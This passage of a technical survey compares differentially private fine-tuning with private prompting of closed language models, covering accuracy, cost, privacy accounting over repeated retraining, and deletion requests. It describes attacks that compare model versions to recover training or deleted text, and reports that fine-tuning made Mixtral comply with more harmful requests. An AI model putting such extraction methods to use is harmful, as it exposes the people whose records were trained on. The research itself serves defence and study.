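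Under all of these methods, the provider still sees the questions people ask the finished system, as Hanke and colleagues point out. The same is true when the provider runs DP-SGD.

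## Private fine-tuning and closed-model methods compared

Methods for closed models do not need the hardware or model access that DP-SGD requires. Whether they are a good substitute depends on their accuracy, their cost and who can see the data. Early comparisons gave opposite results, largely because they used very different models.

### A benchmark of film reviews

Wu and colleagues compared DP in-context learning with published DP-SGD results on SST-2. The DP-SGD results are all for RoBERTa-large, and the figures are percentages of correct answers.

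| Method | Model | ε = 3 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD with ghost clipping | RoBERTa-large | 93.0 | 93.8 | 96.2 |
| DP-SGD with group-wise clipping | RoBERTa-large | 94.2 | 94.9 | 96.2 |
| DP-SGD on biases only | RoBERTa-large | 94.6 | 94.7 | 95.5 |
| DP in-context learning | GPT-3 Davinci | 95.8 | 95.8 | 95.7 |

At ε = 3, DP in-context learning leads by 1.2 points, or about ten of the 872 test reviews. But GPT-3 Davinci has about 500 times as many parameters as RoBERTa-large. Without any examples, Davinci already scored 94.2%, the same as RoBERTa-large after private fine-tuning with group-wise clipping, and the private reviews added less than two points. This small gain also helps explain why privacy doesn't seem to reduce accuracy here, since noise can only remove what the examples added.

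The training data also differ. The DP-SGD experiments used about ten times as many examples, but these were phrases taken from the reviews, while Wu and colleagues used whole sentences. At an ε of 3, DP-SGD therefore protects only a single phrase, while the in-context method protects a whole sentence, so the DP-SGD guarantee is weaker than it looks. But the in-context result holds for at most 10,000 questions, while a model trained with DP-SGD can answer any number. The table can't show which method would do better with the same model and data.

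### A broader comparison

In 2024, Hanke and colleagues tested four methods for closed models: DP in-context learning, PromptPATE, few-shot generation and DP-OPT. They compared these with full DP-SGD, DP-LoRA and private soft prompts on open-weight models of 160 million to 45 billion parameters.

Hanke and colleagues consider leaks at three points: while the customer prepares the prompt, when users send questions and when users receive answers. Fine-tuning and running a local model avoids the first two, since nothing reaches a provider. DP-OPT already needs a local model to write its prompt, and they argue that a customer who has one would do better to fine-tune it.

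Their claim that local fine-tuning reveals nothing to third parties assumes that the customer owns the hardware, but their cost estimates use the price of rented cloud GPUs. A customer who rents has to trust the cloud provider, unless they use confidential computing.

The table shows accuracy on four classification tasks. The MPQA task is to classify short phrases as positive or negative, and the Disaster task is to identify messages about real disasters. All results are for ε = 8, except PromptPATE's, which are for ε < 0.3.

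| Method | Model | SST-2 | TREC | MPQA | Disaster | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptPATE | Claude 2.1 | 95.7 | 79.3 | 92.1 | 71.0 | 84.5 |
| DP-OPT | GPT-3 Davinci | 92.2 | 68.7 | 85.8 | 78.9 | 81.4 |
| DP in-context learning | GPT-4 Turbo | 95.9 | 16.2 | 90.4 | 70.3 | 68.2 |
| Full DP-SGD | RoBERTa-large | 93.5 | 93.7 | 88.2 | 82.2 | 89.4 |
| DP-LoRA | Vicuna 7B | 94.8 | 97.3 | 87.8 | 81.3 | 90.3 |
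| DP-LoRA | Llama 3 8B | 96.0 | 96.8 | 87.3 | 80.8 | 90.2 |

Much of the gap comes from TREC, where GPT-4 Turbo scores no better than guessing among six labels. Hanke and colleagues attribute this to the API, which returned only the 20 most likely tokens, and the correct label was often not among them. Without TREC, PromptPATE with Claude averages 86.3%, compared with 88.0% for DP-LoRA with Llama 3.

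The privacy settings also favour fine-tuning. PromptPATE stopped improving above ε = 0.3, but DP-LoRA gets much worse as ε decreases. At ε = 0.3, DP-LoRA with Vicuna 7B averages 79.4% across the four tasks, five points below PromptPATE with Claude. It overtakes PromptPATE at about ε = 0.7. Hanke and colleagues plotted results at small values of ε, but those plots show PromptPATE with the much weaker GPT-3 Babbage. PromptPATE also used only 400 private records per task, while DP-LoRA trained on between 4,430 and about 67,000.

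Tests that run private fine-tuning and private prompting on the same model give the best evidence about the methods themselves. With Vicuna 7B at ε = 8, DP-LoRA averaged 90.3% on the classification tasks and DP-OPT averaged 75.3%. With OpenLLaMA 13B on questions about scanned documents, DP-LoRA scored 63.1 on word overlap and 70.7 on spelling similarity, while DP in-context learning scored 60.7 and 52.5. With a moderate ε and thousands of records, private fine-tuning performs better than private prompting on the same model.

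Fine-tuning also did better at summarising chat conversations from the SAMSum dataset. The table gives ROUGE-L scores at ε = 8 and estimated costs for training and 10,000 summaries.

| Method | Model | ROUGE-L | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP in-context learning | GPT-3 Davinci | 31.8 | $666 |
| DP in-context learning | GPT-4 Turbo | 33.4 | $3,419 |
| DP-LoRA | BART-Large | 39.1 | $4 |
| DP-LoRA | Vicuna 7B | 40.2 | $17 |
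| DP-LoRA | Mixtral 8x7B | 44.7 | $68 |

BART-Large has only 355 million parameters, but its developers had already trained it to summarise news. The metric gives fine-tuned models a further advantage, because it gives higher scores to summaries that share more words with the human-written references. Hanke and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo's summaries were correct but longer than the references. For example, it reported who had congratulated whom about an exam when the reference gave only the marks. Fine-tuning teaches a model the length and detail of the references, while the keywords used in DP in-context learning convey little of this. The scores therefore matter most to a customer who wants summaries in that style.

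Fine-tuning made Mixtral more likely to comply with harmful requests, a drawback that prompting avoids. Without safety instructions, the model complied with 36% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 64% after ordinary fine-tuning on SAMSum. With DP-LoRA, the figure was 48%. Privacy noise reduced the increase but didn't prevent it, so developers need to test a model's safety again after fine-tuning.

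### Working out the break-even point

Hanke and colleagues estimated the cost of fine-tuning by multiplying running time by $0.69 an hour, a typical price for renting an Nvidia A40 GPU. For closed models, they counted tokens and applied the API prices of 22 May 2024. A SAMSum conversation and its summary total about 166 tokens. Adding one example to the prompt doubles this, and DP in-context learning sends 100 such prompts for each question. At GPT-3 Davinci's price of $2 per million tokens, each summary costs about 6.7 cents.

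Fine-tuning costs money at the start, while DP in-context learning costs more for each question. The number of questions at which the totals are equal is

training cost / (API cost per question − local cost per question).

On SST-2, training Llama 3 8B cost $27.60 for 40 hours on the GPU. Answering 10,000 questions then cost $0.78, compared with $138 for DP in-context learning with GPT-4 Turbo, so fine-tuning becomes cheaper overall after about 2,000 questions. On SAMSum, training BART-Large cost $3.63 and generating 10,000 summaries cost $0.80, compared with $665.91 for the same number of summaries with GPT-3 Davinci. Fine-tuning becomes cheaper in this case after about 55 summaries.

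These figures depend heavily on the API method. DP-OPT sends one prompt per question, and Hanke and colleagues put its cost with GPT-3 Davinci at $2.10 for preparation and $6 per 10,000 questions. At those prices, Llama 3 would become cheaper only after about 49,000 questions. The $6 looks too high, because a 39-token prompt and a 12-token review should cost about $1 per 10,000 questions at the stated price of $2 per million tokens. But RoBERTa-large cost $3.45 to train with DP-LoRA and was slightly more accurate than DP-OPT on SST-2. For simple classification, the amounts are so small that staff time would matter more.

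The estimates also assume that the customer pays for the GPU only while it is working. Keeping one available all day costs $16.56, as much as 1,200 SST-2 questions or about 250 SAMSum summaries with DP in-context learning. A service that handles fewer requests than that per day would pay less for the API, even without counting the cost of training.

Each estimate covers a single training run, so it excludes the search for good settings. That search took 50 trials for private soft prompts, and on MPQA none of the settings worked. API prices can also change quickly. If they fell by 90% while GPU prices stayed the same, the break-even points would rise to about 21,000 questions on SST-2 and 550 summaries on SAMSum.

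### Do the results still hold?

Hanke and colleagues conclude that open-weight models are "strictly preferable" for private adaptation. This still holds for protecting users' questions from a provider, because a customer who runs the model on hardware they control doesn't send the questions to one. The claims about accuracy and cost are based on models and prices from 2024.

API changes can also make a method unusable. Hanke and colleagues could not run few-shot generation on OpenAI's newer chat models because the API no longer gave usable results when they requested token probabilities and adjusted them in the same call.

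Another concern is that models may have seen the test datasets during pretraining. To check, Hanke and colleagues included Pythia, whose public pretraining data didn't contain the classification datasets. Pythia 6.9B still averaged 89.4% with DP-LoRA, so earlier exposure doesn't explain fine-tuning's good results. Nobody outside the companies could check the closed models in the same way.

The choice of tasks is a more serious limitation. A model with 355 million parameters can learn to sort questions into six types, but many customers want a closed model for work that small models can't do. In 2026, *DP-SelFT* still described open-weight models as often less capable than the best proprietary ones, although it didn't measure the gap.

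*DP-ES* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of model can affect accuracy. Its method searches for a good prompt in three rounds. In each round, a language model with no access to the private data writes variations of the best prompts so far. The software then tests six prompts on random samples of ten private records, adds noise to the scores and keeps the best two. With 200 private records and ε ≤ 0.71, the method solved 88.1% of the school maths problems in GSM8K using DeepSeek-V3.2 through an API, and 53.8% using Qwen2.5-7B locally.

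DeepSeek-V3.2 is itself an open-weight model, so this comparison is between a large model and a small one. An organisation with enough hardware could run DeepSeek-V3.2 privately. But most organisations can more easily fine-tune a model of Qwen's size, so they may still have to choose between keeping the data local and using a much stronger model.

The private records probably contributed little to the 88.1%. The noise in each score has a standard deviation of 1, while the scores range only from 0 to 1. If one prompt solves 90% of the problems and another 50%, the better prompt gets the higher noisy score only about 61% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.2 can evidently solve most of these problems with any sensible prompt. For tasks like this, a customer might do nearly as well by writing a prompt without using private data, and would not need to send records to the API for testing.

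Ma and Rajtmajer tested DP-SGD only on DistilGPT2 and GPT-2, but tested the API methods on much stronger models. Their comparison therefore has the opposite flaw to Hanke and colleagues' comparison.

### Learning new facts

Private records are most valuable when they contain information missing from the model's pretraining data. *SynBench* (2025) compared private text generators of 1 to 8 billion parameters and found that quality fell as the private data became less like the pretraining data. It also warns that results may look too good when the supposedly private data were part of pretraining.

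Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2026) designed *ContinuousBench* to rule this out. One of its datasets describes invented creatures, and the other contains news published after the models' training ended. Each has about 200,000 training records, and each main test question asks about a fact that appears in roughly 200 or more of them. Differential privacy should allow a model to learn such facts, since none depends on a single record.

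The researchers generated synthetic text with Gemma 3 models, then trained fresh copies of the same models on it. Using the same model for both steps ensures that any improvement comes from the private data rather than from a stronger model's knowledge. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Training data | Creatures, 1B model | Creatures, 4B model | News, 1B model | News, 4B model |
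|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.1 | 9.6 | 14.1 |
| Real records | 88.2 | 96.4 | 51.3 | 70.4 |
| Synthetic text without privacy | 86.3 | 92.5 | 53.0 | 65.5 |
| Synthetic text from DP-SGD, ε = 100 | 6.9 | 13.7 | 13.7 | 20.6 |
| Synthetic text from DP-SGD, ε = 10 | – | 3.9 | – | 5.8 |
| Private Evolution, ε = 10 | 0.2 | – | 9.2 | – |

DP-SGD transferred very little knowledge even at ε = 100, where the formal guarantee is almost meaningless. The models trained on Private Evolution's text did no better than untrained ones. Training directly on the real records with DP-SGD worked slightly better than using synthetic text but still far worse than training without privacy, so the synthetic text was only part of the problem. Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar names and numbers produce long gradients, which clipping shortens the most. Their private runs already used 16 times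 the usual batch size and took about five times as much computing time as ordinary training.

Private Evolution fails for a different reason. No model could guess the facts about an invented creature, so the texts the method selects from don't contain them. The experiment used a small Gemma model, but a stronger closed model would have the same difficulty. *MAPLE* (Chien and Hu, 2026) tries to give the method a better start by first extracting private metadata from the records. Chien and Hu report better text and fewer API calls in specialised fields, but this doesn't show that the text conveys new facts.

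ContinuousBench didn't test DP in-context learning. That method usually samples records at random, which probably wouldn't work on ContinuousBench either, because only about one record in a thousand contains the answer to a given question. The method would need a private way to find the relevant records.

The experiment also shows why many earlier comparisons look encouraging. The 4B model's synthetic text about creatures scored 0.83 without privacy and 0.73 at ε = 10 on a measure of overall resemblance to the real records, but accuracy on the questions fell from 92.5% to 3.9%. Private training preserved the style and topics of the records but lost most of the facts. *How to DP-fy Your Data*, published half a year earlier, says that DP fine-tuning produces faithful synthetic text even when the private data are very different from the pretraining data. These results contradict that claim for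 factual content.

### Choosing between them

Private fine-tuning is better than private prediction when a service will answer many questions. *Privacy Preserving In-Context-Learning Framework for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a private prediction method but describes fine-tuning as likely to perform better. For only a few hundred questions, DP in-context learning avoids the work of setting up and tuning a training run. Reusable private prompts and synthetic text don't limit the number of questions either, so a high volume alone doesn't rule out a closed model.

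The choice of method depends on the size of the dataset as well as ε. *How to DP-fy Your Data* recommends DP fine-tuning for large datasets when enough computing power is available, and Private Evolution for very small datasets or an ε below 1. The results for PromptPATE with Claude also favour prompting in such cases. However, fine-tuning has no fixed minimum dataset size. With 1,561 training examples and ε = 8, DP-LoRA on the one-billion-parameter Pythia model found the director's name in 90% of questions about films, compared with 81% for few-shot generation with GPT-3 Davinci.

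For tasks that require difficult reasoning, using a stronger model may help more than training a small one on the private records. A customer can check this cheaply by first testing the strong model with a prompt that contains no private data. If it does well, the customer may need neither DP fine-tuning nor Private Evolution. If the task depends on facts found only in the records, the ContinuousBench results give little reason to expect either method to succeed.

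An organisation's trust in the provider can determine which method it chooses, regardless of accuracy. If users' questions must stay within the organisation, it needs a model on hardware it controls. If only the stored records are confidential, it can create a private prompt or synthetic text locally and send that to a closed model. An organisation that already lets the provider process its records can use any of these methods.

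## Adding and replacing data after private training

The third objection by Wu and colleagues concerns changes to the data after training. Deletion requests raise legal questions of their own, but most changes are routine. New records arrive, someone corrects a mistake, this year's contracts replace last year's, or a provider releases a better base model. Retraining after each change takes computing time, and using the same people's records again weakens their privacy.

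### Why nobody can lift one record out of the weights

In the toy example of DP-SGD, record 4 had a clipped gradient of (0.6, 0.8), in a batch of four with a learning rate of 0.1. The record therefore moved the two weights by (−0.015, −0.02), and the whole step moved them from (1, 1) to (0.98, 0.98). A developer who had saved that gradient could undo the record's effect right after the step, which would leave the weights at (0.995, 1).

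One step later, this no longer works. Training computes the next batch's gradients at (0.98, 0.98), but without record 4 it would have computed them at (0.995, 1). Record 4 has changed what the other records contribute, and after thousands of steps no part of any weight can be attributed to it alone. The general way to get the model that training would have produced without record 4 is to repeat the run from the first batch that included it. If each batch draws 1% of the records, that is the hundredth batch on average, so repeating from there saves little compared with starting again.

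All of this also applies to ordinary fine-tuning. DP-SGD makes a model depend less on its data, because training without any one record would have produced each possible model with similar probability.

### What has to run again

To add records, a developer can retrain on the old and new data together or continue training the current model on the new data alone. With 100,000 old records and 5,000 new ones, continuing takes about a twentieth of the computation per pass that retraining does. It also causes no further privacy loss for the old records, by the post-processing property, because the current model is already a private output. Retraining adds to the old records' privacy loss. The new records incur privacy loss from only one training run under either method.

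Continuing training on only the new records makes the average gradient noisier than retraining on all the data. With 100 steps that each use every record, ε = 3 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the noise is about 0.0028C for 5,000 new records and 0.00013C for all 105,000, where C is the clipping norm.

Correcting one record rarely justifies a new training run. The correction removes one record and adds another, so under a guarantee of ε = 1 it changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e² (about 7.4), apart from the δ term. A model retrained on the corrected data would probably behave much like the old one, so the developer can leave the correction for the next scheduled run. A new run is easier to justify when an error appears in hundreds of records, because the model may well have learned it.

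Replacing the whole dataset requires a complete new training run from the pretrained model. Only the new records incur privacy loss from this run, and they incur it once. But the run can't undo the privacy loss that the old records incurred through earlier models, because people may have kept copies of those models or their answers.

A new base model also requires a complete training run, even if the data haven't changed. LoRA's small matrices are corrections to one particular model's weights and generally don't fit another model. The new run adds to the privacy loss for every record, and customers of managed fine-tuning face this whenever a provider retires a model. Private synthetic text avoids the added loss because a developer can train any number of base models on it. However, the ContinuousBench experiments suggest that such text may lack most of the facts in the records.

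Retraining is less of a burden than Wu and colleagues suggest, because only the fine-tuning has to be repeated. Hanke and colleagues estimate that one private LoRA run on Llama 3 8B costs $27.60, so monthly runs would cost about $331 a year if the previous month's settings still work.

### Twelve retrainings in a year

Suppose a company retrains every month on the same records and releases each model, with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ each time. By basic composition, the year's total is ε = 12 and δ = 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. These are valid upper bounds, but *Making the Most of Parallel Composition in Differential Privacy* (2021) notes that basic composition is not tight.

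Jinshuo Dong, Aaron Roth and Weijie Su developed a more accurate way to add up privacy losses in *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019). Their method describes a procedure's privacy with a single number, μ. For an attacker, telling two neighbouring datasets apart is then at least as hard as deciding whether one random number came from a normal distribution with mean 0 or one with mean μ, both with a standard deviation of 1.

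Twelve releases are like twelve such numbers. When the attacker adds them up, the distance between the two centres grows by a factor of 12, but the random spread grows only by a factor of √12. The total μ is therefore μ√12, or about 3.5μ. If the releases have different values of μ, the total is √(μ₁² + μ₂² + …).

To convert μ to ε and δ, let Φ(x) be the probability that a standard normal number is below x. Then

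δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2).

For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this gives μ ≈ 0.268. Multiplying by √12 gives 0.928, and converting back at the same δ gives ε ≈ 4.0. An attacker's odds can then grow by a factor of at most about 55, compared with about 163,000 for ε = 12.

| Training runs that used the record | ε by basic composition | μ | ε by Gaussian accounting, δ = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.27 | 1.0 |
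| 3 | 3 | 0.46 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.66 | 2.7 |
| 12 | 12 | 0.93 | 4.0 |
| 24 | 24 | 1.31 | 6.0 |

To keep the year's total at ε = 1, the company would have to cut μ to 0.077 for each run, which corresponds to an ε of about 0.26.

The calculation treats each run as exactly Gaussian. DP-SGD with random batches is not exactly Gaussian, but *Gaussian Differential Privacy* proves that the combined privacy loss from many very private steps approaches the Gaussian form. A developer can avoid the approximation by entering every step of every run into the usual privacy accountant, which gives twelve runs of 1,000 steps the same total privacy loss as one run of 12,000 steps with the same settings. In Ponomareva and colleagues' example of a million records, a hundred separate one-pass trainings would therefore have a combined ε of 4.62, the same as one run of a hundred passes, rather than 59.

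Each person's total in the table includes only the runs that used their record, so people in the same database can have different totals. Anna, whose record stays in the data all year, has a total of ε = 4. Ben, whose record is in the data only in March, has a total of ε = 1. Later models don't add to his total, because they either train from scratch without his record or continue from the March model, which counts as post-processing.

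If each month's model uses only that month's records, the datasets don't overlap and every record has a total of ε = 1, however many years the company continues. If each model uses the latest three months, every record takes part in three runs and has a total of ε = 1.8. These totals apply to records and not necessarily to people. If Anna writes new emails every month, she takes part in all twelve runs even when the datasets share no email. A user-level guarantee of ε = 1 per run would give her a total of ε = 4.0.

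### Tightening ε

Suppose a company has released a model with ε = 8 and now wants ε = 2. It can retrain with more noise, but the first release still counts toward the total privacy loss. By the Gaussian calculation, the two models together have an ε of about 8.4. The stricter setting protects people whose data is added later, but it would protect everyone only if nobody outside the company had seen the first model or its answers.

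In *Differentially Private Model Merging*, Yin, Zaheer and Li (2026) look for ways to meet a new ε without retraining. They assume a company has already trained several models on the same data with different amounts of noise, as often happens during development. The company can then release one at random or average their weights.

Random selection helps little unless the target ε is close to that of the looser model. The δ of the result is at most the average of the models' δ values at the target ε, weighted by the chance of selecting each one. For example, suppose two models have Gaussian guarantees of ε = 1 and ε = 4 at δ = 10⁻⁵. At a target of ε = 2, the looser model has a δ of about 0.013, so the company could select it only about once in 1,300 draws to keep the overall δ at 10⁻⁵. At a target of ε = 3.5, it could select that model about 11% of the time.

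Averaging can do better because the independent noise in the models partly cancels, but its privacy is harder to calculate. Yin and colleagues prove that if the company knows only each model's ε and δ, it can't claim a better guarantee for the average than for releasing all the models. They derive a tighter bound for independent DP-SGD runs, but only when every step uses the whole dataset. They tested both methods on small image tasks, and on one task a merged model was more accurate than any of the models it combined. Neither method helps once a model with a looser privacy guarantee is public.

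### What two versions of a model reveal

Two results computed from almost the same data can reveal the data that differs. If 99 employees earn $40,000 on average and the average rises to $40,500 when one person joins, the newcomer earns 100 × 40,500 − 99 × 40,000, or $90,000. Neither average reveals this alone. *How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Models* (Jagielski, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar example to explain why updated models leak. In one of its image experiments, access to the model from both before and after the update raised an attacker's accuracy at recognising new training examples from 52% to 79%, where guessing gives 50%.

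In *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2019) recovered whole phrases by comparing a language model before and after an update. They scored each phrase by subtracting each token's probability under the old model from its probability under the new one and adding up the differences. To find phrases, they built them token by token and kept those with the highest scores.

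Researchers trained a small language model on Reddit comments, then retrained it on the same comments plus newsgroup messages about the Middle East. Given the word "Turkey", a search that compared the two models returned "Turkey searched an American plane" as its second result. The phrase occurred six times in the messages and never in the comments. When the search used only the retrained model, the phrase wasn't in the top 10,000 results.

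The score for a planted five-token phrase depended on how the developer updated the model. It was about 3.0 out of 5 after retraining on all the data and between 3.3 and 3.6 after continued training on newer data. It fell to 0.26 when the developer trained on further text before releasing the new version. Under full retraining, adding harmless new text, up to the amount of old text, hardly changed the score.

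Comparison can also expose deleted text. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, fine-tuned language models on a full dataset and again without a tenth of it. Their attack scores each possible next token by

p_after · (p_before / p_after)^w,

where w is 1.4 or 2 depending on the model. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.2 before the deletion and 0.05 after it, while another has 0.5 before and 0.6 after. With w = 2, the scores are 0.8 and 0.42. The attack chooses the first token, although the old model preferred the second.

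On BBC news articles, the attack reproduced the rest of a deleted sentence exactly in 22% of cases for the small model Phi-1.5, compared with 10% when it used only the old version. For Llama 2 7B, the figures were 44% and 38%. On invented patient notes, they were 21% and 14%.

Even a developer who never updates a model may face this kind of attack, because an attacker can use the public base model as the older version. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) compares the base and fine-tuned models at the tokens that the fine-tuned model predicts wrongly. If the text was in the training data, fine-tuning tends to raise the probability of the right token there, even though another token remains more probable. Jun and No (2026), in *JUMP*, tested a related attack on two diffusion language models, which can fill in many missing tokens at once.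 The attack scored 90 and 94 when it used the base model for comparison and 61 and 64 when it did not, on a scale where 50 is chance.

Differential privacy already accounts for such comparisons. If Anna's record is new, the old model was trained without it, so the new model's ε limits what the two versions together reveal about her. If both models were trained on her record, the composed ε applies. This protects each record but not the update as a whole, so an update of 1,000 notes about one disease may still reveal that the hospital is treating it. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues point out that a guarantee that hid the whole update would also prevent the update from making the model much more useful.

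The experiments with noise are less conclusive. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues planted a phrase 50 times, and DP-SGD at ε = 5 reduced its score from 3.94 to 0.00045. But the model's accuracy at predicting the next word also fell from about 23% to 12%, and the model produced little except common words. Their models were small and trained from scratch, and private training works worst for such models. Wu, Pang and colleagues also found that noise weakened their attack only when it ruined the model. They added noise only when retraining after the deletion, so the original model had no protection. Neither group tested a pretrained model that had been fine-tuned privately from the start.

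### Training on new data only

Continuing to train the last private model is the simplest way to avoid adding to the privacy loss of old records. If each month's update uses only new records at ε = 1, no record's total ε exceeds 1. The model may forget what it learned earlier, and Jagielski and colleagues note that preventing this requires a low learning rate and few passes over the new data.

With this method, an attacker can come closer to the proven limit on privacy loss. Jagielski and colleagues tested it with DP-SGD on updates of 100 clothing images. For guarantees between ε = 0.12 and 1.09, their attack established lower bounds on the true ε that ranged from half to just over a quarter of the guaranteed value in several settings. Earlier audits of single models had found lower bounds five to ten times smaller than the guarantee. When the developer retrained on all the data instead,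 the attack could not show any privacy loss. A high ε is therefore riskier on a small update than on a full retraining.

Developers can reduce the noise by updating less often. For the same ε and number of full-batch steps, a quarterly update with 15,000 records has about a third of the noise of a monthly update with 5,000, but the model is up to three months out of date.

### A budget for each block of data

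A developer who wants to reuse old records, but not forever, can divide the data into blocks, such as one for each month, and give each block its own privacy budget. Mathias Lécuyer and colleagues introduced this method in 2019 with Sage, a platform for private machine learning. Each training run uses up part of the budget of every block it trains on, and the platform retires a block when its budget runs out. New blocks arrive with full budgets, so training can continue indefinitely.

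For example, a company could set a total privacy budget of ε = 4 for each monthly block of data and retrain every month at ε = 1 on the latest twelve blocks. Each block would reach its limit after twelve runs and then be dropped. With a single budget for the whole database, all training would have to stop after the first year.

In large companies, many teams compete for the same blocks of data. PrivateKube, which Tao Luo and colleagues presented in 2021, adds privacy budgets to Kubernetes, a widely used system for assigning computing jobs to machines. Unlike a processor, privacy budget can't be reused after a job ends, so the system needs a different rule for deciding which jobs to run. In tests on Amazon reviews, its rule allowed more models to be trained than existing methods did under the same overall privacy guarantee.

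Developers may also want to choose the next run's ε after seeing the previous model. Ordinary composition rules assume that developers fixed every ε in advance. A privacy filter allows for such choices by blocking any run that would take the total privacy loss over the limit. *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (2026) examines when these filters are valid for the full privacy curve. They are valid, for example, when each procedure in the series amounts to some number of repetitions of the same mechanism.

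### Correlated noise for a stream

DP-SGD needs randomly drawn batches to get the privacy benefit of subsampling, so it doesn't suit a developer who wants to process records in the order they arrive. DP-FTRL, which Peter Kairouz, Brendan McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2021, instead adds noise that partly cancels from one step to the next.

With a constant learning rate, the weights after step t depend on the sum of all the gradients so far. If each step adds independent noise, the noise in that sum grows with √t. DP-FTRL instead adds noise to sums over blocks of steps, arranged in a tree of single steps, pairs, groups of four and so on. The sum for the first seven steps is the total of the noisy sums for steps 1–4, steps 5–6 and step 7, so it contains three noise draws instead of seven.

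Each record now affects several blocks, so each noise draw must be larger. With 1,024 steps and one use of each record, a record enters 11 blocks, so each draw needs √11 times the noise. The sum after 1,023 steps contains ten draws, so its noise is √10 × √11, or about 10.5, times that of a single step in the independent method. With independent noise, the same sum would have √1,023, or about 32, times the noise of a single step.

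Matrix factorisation generalises this idea. Let G hold one gradient per row, and let A be the matrix that turns these rows into running sums. The developer writes A as a product BK and releases B(KG + Z), where Z is independent noise. This equals the true sums AG plus the correlated noise BZ. K determines how strongly one record can affect the noisy quantities, and B determines how the noise Z enters the sums. An optimiser can search for the B and K that give the least error. Independent noise and the tree are special cases.

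McKenna and colleagues point out that such methods have to store earlier noise. In the tree example, the software holds up to ten noise vectors. At 2 bytes per number, these take up 140 GB for a model with 7 billion weights, but only 0.4 GB for 20 million LoRA parameters. JAX-Privacy includes tools for choosing the correlations and can spread the noise generation across machines.

Google has used DP-FTRL to train models that suggest the next word on phone keyboards. Those models are far smaller than current language models, but the setting resembles a continuing stream of private text. The model can be trained on new records without rerunning training on old ones, although the privacy calculation must account for how often each person contributes.

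### A separate adapter for each data owner

If several hospitals hold separate collections, each can train its own adapter, a set of LoRA matrices for the same base model, with differential privacy. Adding a hospital then means training one more adapter, and replacing a hospital's data means retraining only that hospital's adapter. An adapter with 20 million parameters takes up 0.04 GB. If nobody's records appear in more than one collection, releasing all the adapters gives the same privacy guarantee as releasing only the one with the weakest guarantee.

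The system must then choose an adapter for each question or combine the adapters into a single model. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *When Privacy Hurts Mergeability*, tested the second option with complete fine-tuned models. They privately trained a separate RoBERTa-large model on each of eight language tasks at ε = 4. The separate models averaged 80.6. Averaging their weights into one model reduced the score to 72.6, and the best existing merging method scored 74.7.

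Merging moves the weights away from the point that training found for each task. The resulting increase in loss is roughly at most

½ × (sharpest curvature of the loss) × (distance moved)².

Liu, Wei and colleagues found that DP training increased both the sharpness of the loss and the distance from the pretrained model in their image experiments. Their method, DP-Merging, computes a noisy gradient, takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and then updates the weights using a second noisy gradient computed there. This favours flatter regions of the loss. A penalty also keeps the weights close to the pretrained model.

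With DP-Merging, the best merged model scored 77.0, so more than half the original drop in score from merging remained. The method also needs two private gradients per step, which adds computation and requires more noise for the same ε. The experiments used batches of 16 examples, an unfavourable setting for private training, so larger batches might change the results.

Keeping the adapters separate avoids this loss if the system can select the right one for each question. FlexOlmo, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, extends this approach by having each data owner train an expert, an extra set of layers, alongside a frozen public model. A router sends each token to suitable experts, and an operator can leave out any owner's expert without retraining the rest. Separating the data by owner doesn't guarantee differential privacy. To provide that guarantee, each owner would have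 to train their expert with DP-SGD, and any part of the router that depends on private documents would need noise too.

### Keeping records outside the weights

Retrieval avoids training. The records stay in a database, and for each question the system puts the most relevant ones in the prompt. A correction takes effect with the next question, and a new base model can use the same database immediately. But ordinary retrieval offers no protection against a user who asks the model to repeat its prompt.

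Private retrieval adds noise to the answer, much as private in-context learning does. Tatsuki Koga, Ruihan Wu and Kamalika Chaudhuri proposed a version in 2024 that divides the retrieved documents among several prompts and combines the model's outputs by a vote on each token. The system also generates a token without any documents. It uses more of the privacy budget on a private vote only when a noisy test finds that the documents make a difference. Common words therefore use little of the budget, and most of it goes to names, numbers and other content from the records. A fact still has to appear in several documents to win the vote.

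Like private in-context learning, private retrieval replaces the privacy loss from each retraining with a privacy loss from each question. In the example of monthly retraining, a total of ε = 4.0 for the year covered twelve models, each able to answer any number of questions. Suppose a retrieval system has the same total, chooses single-token answers by a noisy vote, and one record could affect every answer. Each vote count then needs noise with a standard deviation of about 15 for 100 questions and about 152 for 10,000. At the higher noise level, a token that received all the votes from 100 prompts would beat a single alternative only 68% of the time.

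Retrieval can't use random sampling to reduce this noise, because it has to find the particular records that contain the answer. Instead, it can deduct from a record's privacy budget only when a question retrieves that record. A rarely needed note then keeps most of its budget, while a note about a common complaint may use up its budget within days.

The system must stop using a record once that record's privacy budget is used up. New records start with full budgets, so a service that replaces its data often can keep answering questions. If the archive is fixed and questions keep coming, the useful records eventually run out of budget, and private training becomes the better choice.

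## Whether a deletion request requires retraining

Most changes to the data can wait for the next scheduled training run, but a deletion request may come with a legal deadline. The claim of Wu and colleagues that such a request forces complete retraining needs three premises:

1. Erasure law applies to a model's weights as well as to stored records.
2. The weights of a privately trained model still carry the deleted record's influence.
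3. Only retraining removes that influence.

Whether the first premise is true depends on the model. The second is true, although a small ε keeps the influence small. Whether the third is true depends on what counts as removal.

### When erasure law applies to a model

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people the right to make an organisation erase their personal data on certain grounds, such as withdrawn consent or unlawful processing. This clearly covers stored records, so a developer who receives a valid request has to delete the record from the training files, even if the model is differentially private. The article doesn't mention trained models. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) quotes draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, which warned in 2020 that erasure "may not be possible without re-training the model" or deleting it.

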